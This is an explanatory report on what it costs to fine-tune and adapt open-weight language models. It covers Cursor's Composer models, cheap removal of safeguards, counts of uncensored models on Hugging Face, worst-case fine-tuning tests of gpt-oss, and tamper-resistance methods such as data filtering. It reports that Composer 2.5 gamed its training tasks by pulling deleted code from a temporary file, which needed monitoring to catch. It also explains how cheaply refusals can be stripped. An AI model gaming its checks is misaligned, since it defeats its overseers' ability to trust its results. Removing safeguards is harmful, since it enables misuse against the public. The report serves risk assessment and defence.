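The largest gain was on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions, so it closely resembles the training tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, Composer 2 scored barely higher than the score Moonshot reported for Kimi. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work through a computer's command line, the gain was about 11 points even against Moonshot's reported score.

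Cursor also found that reinforcement learning raised both the model's average score and its best score over several attempts at the same task. If the training had only made the model more reliable at choosing solutions it already knew, the best score should have risen little. Cursor concludes that the model learned to solve more problems. The finding by Akgül and colleagues may not hold for a large run on long tasks, though Cursor's result doesn't refute it, because Cursor trained a much larger model on different tasks.

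### Composer 2.5 and the likely bill

Cursor released Composer 2.5 on May 18, as The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports. Cursor started from the same Kimi weights but used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type of task, software removed a feature from a working program, and the model had to rebuild it well enough to pass the original tests. The model sometimes cheated, once by recovering a deleted part of the program from a leftover temporary file, and Cursor needed monitoring software to find such cases.

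This time, Cursor put its own share of the compute at 85%, up from three quarters. That means its compute rose from three times the base model's to 5.7 times, nearly doubling relative to the base. Cursor has not published the calculation behind either percentage or said how its compute was split between continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. It gave the first figure while answering complaints that it had hidden the base model, so it had an interest in stressing its own work.

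The extra training seems to have helped. By Cursor's own figures, scores rose from 61.7% to 69.3% on Terminal-Bench and from 73.7% to 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* cites an independent index of coding agents from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which ranked Composer 2.5 third, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Cursor has not given a cost in dollars, but it was probably in the tens of millions. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on between 15 trillion and 32 trillion tokens, about the amounts DeepSeek used for V3 and V4-Flash, the base model would have taken 2.8 to 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the chip and price assumptions used for V4-Flash, Cursor's share would have cost roughly $19 million to $41 million for Composer 2 and $36 million to $78 million for Composer 2.5. Low chip utilization during reinforcement learning would raise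 these figures, while Cursor's newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic would reduce them.

### The same shift at OpenAI

Leading developers have also moved compute from pretraining to later stages. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made it worthwhile to use more compute for post-training.

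Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a developer could spend the same $2 million on post-training and reach similar performance with $20 million of pretraining. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies from test to test. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, chose a smaller model for GPT-5 and expanded its post-training as far as time and data allowed. Developing GPT-5 probably still took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI ran more experiments.

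In September 2025, Epoch AI expected this shift to be temporary. It cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million post-training stage would cost $200 million after eight months, as much as the pretraining in the original example. Developers would then have to increase their total training compute again to keep improving their models at the same pace.

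The shift makes a model's pretraining cost a less reliable guide to what its developer spent. Post-training took less than 0.2% of V3's GPU-hours, but Cursor's additional training accounted for most of the compute used to train Composer 2.

### Light and heavy adaptation

| Adaptation | Cost of the added training | Compared with pretraining the base |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, LoRA on 30 million tokens | $180 | 0.003% of the cost |
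| DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 | about 5% of the cost |
| Composer 2 | probably tens of millions of dollars | about 3 times the compute |
| Composer 2.5 | probably tens of millions of dollars | about 5.7 times the compute |

Light adaptation, which includes most LoRA jobs and short reinforcement learning runs on small models, costs from a few dollars to a few thousand. An individual can pay for it and do it on rented chips. Heavy adaptation costs from hundreds of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. It takes hundreds of chips, a large supply of tasks with reliable scoring, and engineers who can keep the system running, so mainly funded companies can do it. The boundary is blurry. A well-funded university group, for example, could pay for a run like R1's but might struggle to design it.

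A company that can afford heavy adaptation still saves money by starting from someone else's model. On the assumptions above, Cursor avoided a pretraining run that would have cost $6 million to $14 million. It also avoided collecting trillions of tokens of general text and doing much of the research that precedes such a run. That research usually costs several times as much as the run.

Reinforcement learning cannot easily make up for a weak base model, because the model has to succeed at some attempts before there is anything to reinforce. Epoch AI notes that the method works much better on a strong base for this reason. Cursor similarly reports, in Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, that better knowledge in the base model reliably produced a better coding agent.

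Once Cursor had access to far more compute, it gave up the saving from starting with an open-weight model. SpaceX bought the company, and by June 2026 Cursor was training a model from scratch with 10 to 20 times the compute of its earlier ones, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. Moon (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor, in July. An open-weight base is therefore most valuable to companies that can pay for one expensive training run but not for the whole research program behind a new model. Whether such a company legally becomes the provider of a new model is a separate question.

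The cost of heavy adaptation limits who can do the training, but anyone can use the result once the developer publishes it. DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT License, so anyone could download the result of its $294,000 run, whereas Cursor offers Composer only through its own service. Copying the improvement into another model can also be cheap. Akgül and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters to imitate four models that had been through reinforcement learning. With only 100 mathematics problems each, the adapters brought the base models to the same accuracy as the reinforcement-learned models on two standard tests.

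## What a small fine-tuning budget can and cannot change

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, draw out abilities it already has, or add knowledge and skills it lacks. A few dollars can be enough to change behavior or draw out an ability, but adding broad new ability takes far more data and computing, as it did for Cursor's Composer models. The distinction matters for judging the risk of cheap modification, because making a model willing to help with a cyberattack does not make it any better at cyberattacks.

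### Why new ability takes more data

A chat model that refuses a request could often have answered it. In pretraining it learned to continue almost any kind of text, and post-training then made a refusal the more probable response to certain requests. Further training only has to make the answer more probable again, since the model can already produce it. This change also carries over across topics, so the training examples don't have to cover them all.

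Thinking Machines estimates that typical data holds 1 bit of information per token, so ten examples of 1,000 tokens each hold roughly 10,000 bits, or little more than a kilobyte. That can be enough to change a model's habits, but not to teach it chemistry or programming. If a model tuned on ten examples gives detailed answers about subjects that don't appear in them, it must have learned those subjects before fine-tuning.

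Drawing out an ability means getting a model to do reliably what it could already do some of the time. Akgül and colleagues did this for at most $25 per model, using 50 mathematics problems that the base model sometimes solved. Clear instructions, access to software tools and repeated attempts can have a similar effect without training.

New knowledge has to come from the data. A model that has never seen a company's price list can't work it out from ten polite replies to customers, and learning one price doesn't reveal the others. The amount of data therefore grows with the amount to be learned. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, which compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, used about 20 billion tokens for continued pretraining. Training V4-Flash once on that much text would cost $120,000 at Together AI's price, compared with $180 for the example job. New skills, such as carrying out a long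 task without supervision, also require many practice attempts and a reliable way to score them.

A model that refuses every question on a test scores zero, even if it could have answered correctly, so a large gain in score after fine-tuning may come entirely from fewer refusals.

### Removing safeguards

Anyone who holds a model's weights can quickly and cheaply remove the safeguards trained into them. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarizes the best-known early evidence, from 2023. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat. Tuning on ten examples overrode many of the safeguards in both models, and cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tuned models also complied with kinds of harmful requests that were not in the examples. The researchers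 concluded that the tuning had revealed behavior already present in the models rather than adding new behavior.

Fine-tuning models on popular data sets that contained nothing harmful also weakened the safeguards, though less. A likely reason is that such data sets consist almost entirely of helpful answers, so training on them makes a model more likely to answer than to refuse. A company that tunes a model for customer service may therefore weaken its safeguards without meaning to, and should test them again afterwards.

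Both models are now old, and OpenAI has since started testing tuned models for harmful output and is closing its fine-tuning service. Newer evidence on open-weight models is similar. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Financial Times reporters removed the protections from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware.

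Altering a leading model costs more, but not much by the standards of AI development. Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU-hours and $4,400 to alter GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, and test how well its refusals would hold up, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. That is less than a thousandth of the estimated cost of pretraining V4-Flash. The altered model refused only about 2%, 3% and 12% of the harmful requests in three standard tests. Its scores on science tests stayed the same, and it lost only a few percent on parts of the cybersecurity testing.

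### How many altered models are in circulation

Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one that someone else has altered. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that the number of models altered with one popular technique rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026.

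A broader search by the security research company 10a Labs, reported in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with removing safeguards, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 were original altered models, while 8,164 were compressed copies and the rest were merged models and training data sets. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a tool that automates the removal of safeguards appeared in late 2025.

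These counts are approximate. 10a Labs used a language model to classify the repositories and did not have people check a sample. It also searched only Hugging Face, so it missed private copies and models on other platforms. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or less than 2%. 10a Labs found only slightly more a year later, probably because the two studies identified altered models differently.

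The number of people using these models is harder to measure. The creator of one tool told the Financial Times that models made with it had 13 million downloads, but one person or program can download a model repeatedly. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used altered models. It classified a quarter as explicitly malicious and judged that the rest could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

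The number of altered models also doesn't measure how much harm they can do. About 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs found contain models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a laptop or a home graphics card but are much weaker than the leading models. Some also refuse more than their labels suggest. 10a Labs cites an earlier study of 8,608 altered models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

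### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI has made the most detailed public attempt to measure how much fine-tuning can add to a model's dangerous abilities. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, the company fine-tuned the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as a capable attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers usually test only the version they release, although an attacker can change an open-weight model before using it. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

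They imagined an attacker who couldn't train such a model from scratch but could do a lot of further training. The attacker had technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

The study covered biology and cybersecurity, two of the three areas in OpenAI's policy on severe risks. It left out AI self-improvement because Wallace and colleagues considered the model far from dangerous in that area. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for concern if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

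The researchers first produced a version of the model that almost never refused unsafe requests but kept its scores on general tests. For biology, they used reinforcement learning with a web browser and specialist data. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 competition puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a message to find hidden text.

The biology tests compared the tuned model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High threshold. The cybersecurity tests compared it only with o3.

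| Test | Tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests run by OpenAI | one point higher on one, lower on three | generally the highest, often by a small margin |
| Biology, four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | about the same on average | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional-level security puzzles | lower | not compared |
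| Attacks on simulated computer networks | both 0% without hints | not compared |

The biology results show that refusals can hide much of a model's ability. The released model scored zero on one test of long written answers because it refused the questions. After tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using the browser. The tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had created training data specifically for that task.

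The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The extra training raised its score on professional puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, and training on puzzles did little to correct them. Other techniques, including training on a stronger model's solutions, added no more than four percentage points.

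According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in either area even after this training.

The study was well resourced and used OpenAI's own training software, so it is more useful as a rough upper limit than as a measure of what a hobbyist could do. If OpenAI's researchers could barely improve the model's hacking, someone with $180 probably couldn't do better. A hobbyist could remove the refusals but would struggle to reproduce the biology training.

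The result is uncertain even as an upper limit. The specialist data sets were fairly small, the software tools were simple, and most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that further pretraining might add knowledge that reinforcement learning did not. They didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it was deciding whether to release its own product.

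### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

The study's finding about how much fine-tuning adds may still hold, but its account of what open-weight models can do is out of date. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that this open-weight model's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model released in December 2025.

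Open-weight models now take less time to match the capabilities of closed ones. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the delay at less than a year. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a delay in cybersecurity of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months for two models from 2026. Sebastian Raschka, a language-model engineer, found that open-weight models mostly trailed by two to six months on a general index at release, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model scored 337 on this index and the best closed model 368.

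Progress in hacking has been especially clear. In 2025, gpt-oss could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network that they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that the model completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, while the best US models averaged 28.5. The network was weakly defended, and nobody was watching for intruders. It also differed from OpenAI's, so the comparison with gpt-oss is only rough.

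GLM-5.3 followed in August. Anthropic tested whether the model could turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, and it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also cites CAISI's own finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

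GLM-5.3 might seem to contradict the gpt-oss result. *GLM-5.3* reports that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, which more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai says this ability grew faster than expected as post-training increased. Further training can therefore add a great deal of dangerous ability, even when the developer isn't aiming for it.

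The two results are compatible if the scale and variety of training matter. OpenAI added specialized training to gpt-oss, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Z.ai expanded the main post-training of a model meant for long coding tasks, which exercise the general skills that gpt-oss lacked. Z.ai doesn't say what this cost, but the work resembles Cursor's heavy adaptation much more than a $180 fine-tuning job.

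### Large gains on narrow tasks

A small budget can produce a large improvement when the task is narrow and good examples are available. Gong and colleagues, for example, tuned models to predict journal prestige. The models read a short description of a research idea and chose one of four levels of journal, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

In management research, the best result came from a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters, which Gong and colleagues trained on 4,479 examples using about $1.50 of chip time.

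| Who or what made the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 leading general models | 31.1% |
| Majority vote of journal editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Tuned 4-billion-parameter model | 59.2% |

The same small design, tuned separately for each of seven other social sciences, averaged 58.1%. Leading general models averaged about 32%.

Each example had one of four labels, which carries at most 2 bits of information, so the labels supplied about 9,000 bits in total. That was enough because the model could already read a research proposal and only had to learn which features go with which level of journal. The information was also new to the model in practice, since general models given instructions from experts were far less accurate.

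The test in management had only 120 items, so the 59.2% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is still much smaller than the gap with the general models. The general models received instructions but no training on the task, so they might also have improved with tuning. Journal prestige is also only a rough measure of an idea's quality. Larger tuned models coped better with other fields and formats but did no better on the original task. A small tuned model can therefore replace a large general one for a fixed, repetitive job, but it is less dependable when the job changes.

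For a hospital or a small company, this may be the most valuable use of open weights. The organization can run the model on its own computers without sending data to a provider, and nobody else can change or withdraw the model later. AISI lists these among the benefits of open-weight release, along with some safety research that needs access to the weights.

Dangerous tasks are usually harder to learn this way. Publishers had already produced the labels that Gong and colleagues needed, and each answer was a single choice. An attack on a computer network, by contrast, takes many steps that depend on one another, and few public records show how to carry one out from start to finish. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. But a harmful task that is narrow and has plenty of training examples could still be cheap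 to teach.

### What cost predicts about danger

The price of a modification is a fair guide to who can make it, but a much weaker guide to how much harm the modified model could do. Fine-tuning on a tiny budget can almost completely change whether a model helps with harmful tasks while barely changing how well it can do them, so the danger depends mainly on what the base model can already do.

For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks in the internal test, while DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, the successor to V4-Flash, scored 0%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Removing the refusals might cost about the same for both models, but only GLM-5.3 would then sometimes complete this kind of attack when asked. Developers should therefore test a model with its refusals removed to learn the risk of releasing it, as OpenAI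 did.

Hardware limits who can use the most capable models. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the best open-weight model that fits on one chip scores 23 points below the leading closed model on a general index, according to a Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Someone who wants to modify a model but can't afford a large server has to rent one or accept a weaker model. For those who want a capable model without safeguards, running it can be harder than altering it.

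Comparing each new model only with those already available can also hide a growing danger. OpenAI judged that gpt-oss added little risk partly because other open-weight models could already do almost as much. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each pass this test and together bring open-weight models to the High threshold, so developers also need to consider each model's absolute capabilities.

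## Making released models more expensive to misuse

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't stop people from retraining it, but it can try to make harmful retraining cost more. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that safeguards inside the weights can at most raise that cost, because enough further training on enough data will undo any of them. Removing the refusals trained into most chat models costs a few dollars or less.

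Developers have two main ways to make a released model more expensive to misuse. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or use training methods that make safeguards harder to undo.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If a model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker has to supply it as new training data, which costs more than reversing a refusal. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data. For the others, software first removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter looked only for keywords and removed about 8% of the documents. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored the harmless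 ones.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The original test was easy to game (always choosing the longest answer scored 46%), so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models knew much less about these topics than the unfiltered one and did about as well on general knowledge, common sense and reading. This is encouraging, but the result may not carry over to a leading model. All the models were fairly weak, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered one got half of the original biology questions right.

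The researchers then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The safeguard withstood all of this training, while the comparison safeguards, which the team added after pretraining, failed after less than a tenth as much. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the comparison safeguards. Filtering therefore also protects against companies accidentally weakening a model's safeguards.

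The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model, but the whole filtering job took 80 H100s about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports about 20,000 H100-hours for training a model of the same size on the same amount of text, so filtering took about 14% as many GPU-hours as training. A developer can use the filtered data for more than one model, though.

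A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a research abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the biology questions. Circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful text, prevented this. Combining it with filtering protected better than either method alone, but no combination withstood every test. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document can also read it without the model. However, the model could still help that person by explaining a highly technical document.

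Filtering also doesn't suit every kind of harm. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to work for whole fields of science and engineering, but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, which a few examples can restore. OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Success may depend on details that developers rarely publish, such as how much data the filter removed.

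Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate users. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for trusted biologists, but that would double the training bill. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a cheaper arrangement, in which a single model learns each dangerous subject in a separate module that the developer can switch off or remove before release. AE Studio, the company that led the work, reports that one such model can approximate several separately filtered ones at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

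### Filtering hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried filtering on a much larger model in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks while developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* says Moonshot had found such material in the text for mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses selected data, and in the tasks for reinforcement learning. The company kept the general coding material.

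K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, as The Next Web reported in October 2026. Filtering therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker who can keep trying would need about 12% more attempts per successful attack with the filtered model. But filtering may instead have made some tasks impossible and left others just as easy, and an average score can't show which happened.

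Hacking is probably harder to filter out of training data than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai expected as the company expanded its general post-training, which suggests that a model can learn much of the skill without training aimed at hacking. Moonshot removed hacking material only from the later stages of training, so its model may have learned some of it earlier.

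Moonshot's comparison covers the model as released. It doesn't measure how much further training it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points, so it doesn't show what undoing the filtering would cost. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would extend what the most capable models can do in cyberattacks. It acknowledges that K3.1 Pro can still find security flaws, but says it does so less well than other advanced models, according to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026).

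### Putting a price on tamper resistance

To measure tamper resistance, researchers train a protected model on the restricted material and record how much training it takes before the safeguard fails. Some measure the training in tokens and others in steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Steps are a poor unit for comparing studies because the amount of text per step varies. O'Brien and colleagues' test had 10,000 steps of about 30,000 tokens each. With half as many tokens per step, the same amount of text would have taken 20,000 steps.

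Dollars are easier to compare. For the 305 million tokens that the filtered biology models withstood, the method used for V4-Flash gives:

1. Six operations × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens is about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.
2. A chip that performs 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour takes about 14 hours.
3. At $2 an hour, that costs $28.

The actual test took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours, so the chips ran less efficiently than this estimate assumes. Those GPU-hours would cost $68 at $2 each, or $222 at the autumn 2026 H200 price of $6.53. Together AI charges $104 to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens.

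A figure of around $100 is therefore reasonable, but it is a minimum, because the safeguard was still holding when the test ended. The maximum is the cost of training an equivalent model that includes the missing knowledge, about 20,000 GPU-hours or $40,000, because nobody would pay more than that to restore it. The evidence doesn't narrow the cost of undoing the filtering any further.

Training V4-Flash on 305 million tokens would cost $1,830 at Together AI's price. It is unknown whether a filtered version of such a large model would withstand that much training. Larger models usually learn more from the same amount of text, which helps an attacker.

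*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested how model size changes the effect of filtering training data, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. It compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical words and phrases, in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing words and phrases left the largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For removing documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models. However, larger models also needed a smaller share of their original training compute to regain the lost ability, so a filter that looks stronger at first may not take proportionally more compute to undo.

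### Training methods that resist tampering

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning tends to be fragile, possibly because it hides knowledge more than it erases it. For Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing a well-known unlearning method took a thirteenth as much text as undoing their strongest filter, and two thirds as much as undoing the filter that removed whole documents. The second comparison shows a much smaller advantage for filtering than O'Brien and colleagues found.

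In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved the suppression of knowledge into pretraining. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them to make the model slightly worse at predicting medical text, in one step after every 50 ordinary steps. They then measured how much medical text each finished model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1 billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens, while one with both filtering and suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many.

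That is a large relative gain, but it starts from almost nothing:

| Safeguard | Parameters | Further training | Outcome | Chip time at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering biology documents (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | still holding | $28 |
| Filtering medical documents (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens | undone | about a tenth of a cent |
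| Filtering and suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | undone | 3 cents |

Glarou and Jaggi themselves describe these amounts as small. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining.

Model size can't explain such a large difference between the two filtering results. The studies probably differ mostly in what they count as recovery. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer expert questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it predicted medical text. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style, long before it learns enough to answer hard questions. The question test is more relevant for judging danger. But its result comes from the team that developed the filter, and the medical studies are a reason not to assume that filtering always provides as much resistance.

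The trend with model size is more promising for suppression than for filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the compute needed to undo a safeguard can be expressed as a share of pretraining compute. For filtering alone, that share fell from about 0.006% in their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, to 0.0005% in the largest. With suppression, it stayed between 0.01% and 0.02% at all four sizes. If it stayed at 0.01% for a model like V4-Flash, undoing the safeguard would cost about $570 in chip time, though this estimate extrapolates very far from small models and a single subject.

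### The 2026 tests of open-weight safeguards

Most other tamper-resistant methods try to protect refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested them by applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, with 40 settings for each combination of model and kind of tampering. Some kinds imitated a company tuning a model for a harmless purpose, and others imitated deliberate misuse.

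Tampering counted as successful only if it made the model more compliant with harmful requests and lowered its score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. The second condition matters because a damaged model may agree to everything and still be useless. The team scored answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

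Five of the 21 models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B with special defenses. Hossain and colleagues used the defense developers' published weights, so the failures weren't caused by mistakes in rebuilding the defenses. An earlier abstract of *TamperBench* named one defense as the leader, but the final version concludes that current defenses of this kind largely fail.

Such a search is cheap. At Together AI's minimum of $4 per job for most small models, 40 fine-tuning jobs cost $160, and an attacker who found good settings early would pay much less.

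The 21 models that the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes as leading were popular, but none had more than about 8 billion parameters. The team ran some further tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, still far smaller than V4-Flash. The main tests concentrated on refusals and did not cover data filtering, so they don't contradict O'Brien and colleagues.

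Developers of defenses often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers test them, the best last only several hundred, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite. With steps as large as those in the biology test, 300 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $3 at Together AI's price. The same training on V4-Flash would cost about $55.

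Most leading open-weight models have no public figure for how well they resist adversarial fine-tuning. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* had found only one, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before its release. The paper lists 16 unsolved problems. Several concern measurement, including how to test a model against the full range of tampering with limited computing power. Others concern filtering training data, such as whether larger models need stricter filters because they learn more from the few documents that slip through.

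Safeguards on closed models can cost far more to defeat than those on open-weight models, and the provider can repair a weakness after someone finds it. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that co-led the *TamperBench* study, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four hosted models. It reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it ran, at estimated costs of up to $14,000. The costs for the four models varied more than a hundredfold, so keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee strong protection.

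### Whether a higher cost deters misuse

Critics of tamper-resistant safeguards argue that the costs these safeguards impose on attackers will soon disappear. The cost of expertise, which can exceed the cost of the fine-tuning itself, may disappear first. AI agents can now set up training software, find faults and compare results, so an attacker pays mainly for chips and data.

Computing also gets cheaper over the years, though rental prices rose in 2026. If hardware loses 28% of its value each year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, a safeguard that costs $100 to undo today would cost about $37 to undo in three years. For a safeguard to still cost $10,000 to undo by then, it would have to cost about $27,000 to undo today. Released weights stay in circulation, which is why the UK AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, calls the hacking abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible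 risk of misuse."

The upper limit on the cost a safeguard can impose on an attacker also falls. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given level of ability by three quarters a year, the rate Patel and colleagues cited, training a model equivalent to V4-Flash from scratch would cost about $88,000 in three years. Even a perfect safeguard would then add no more than about $88,000 to the costs of an attacker who has the right data.

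The usual argument for these safeguards is that they don't have to stop everyone. Someone acting on impulse may give up if removing a safeguard takes several days of work and a few hundred dollars. A delay also gives defenders time to repair software or prepare for a new biological threat. This is plausible, but the technical studies measure how hard tampering is, not how people respond to that difficulty.

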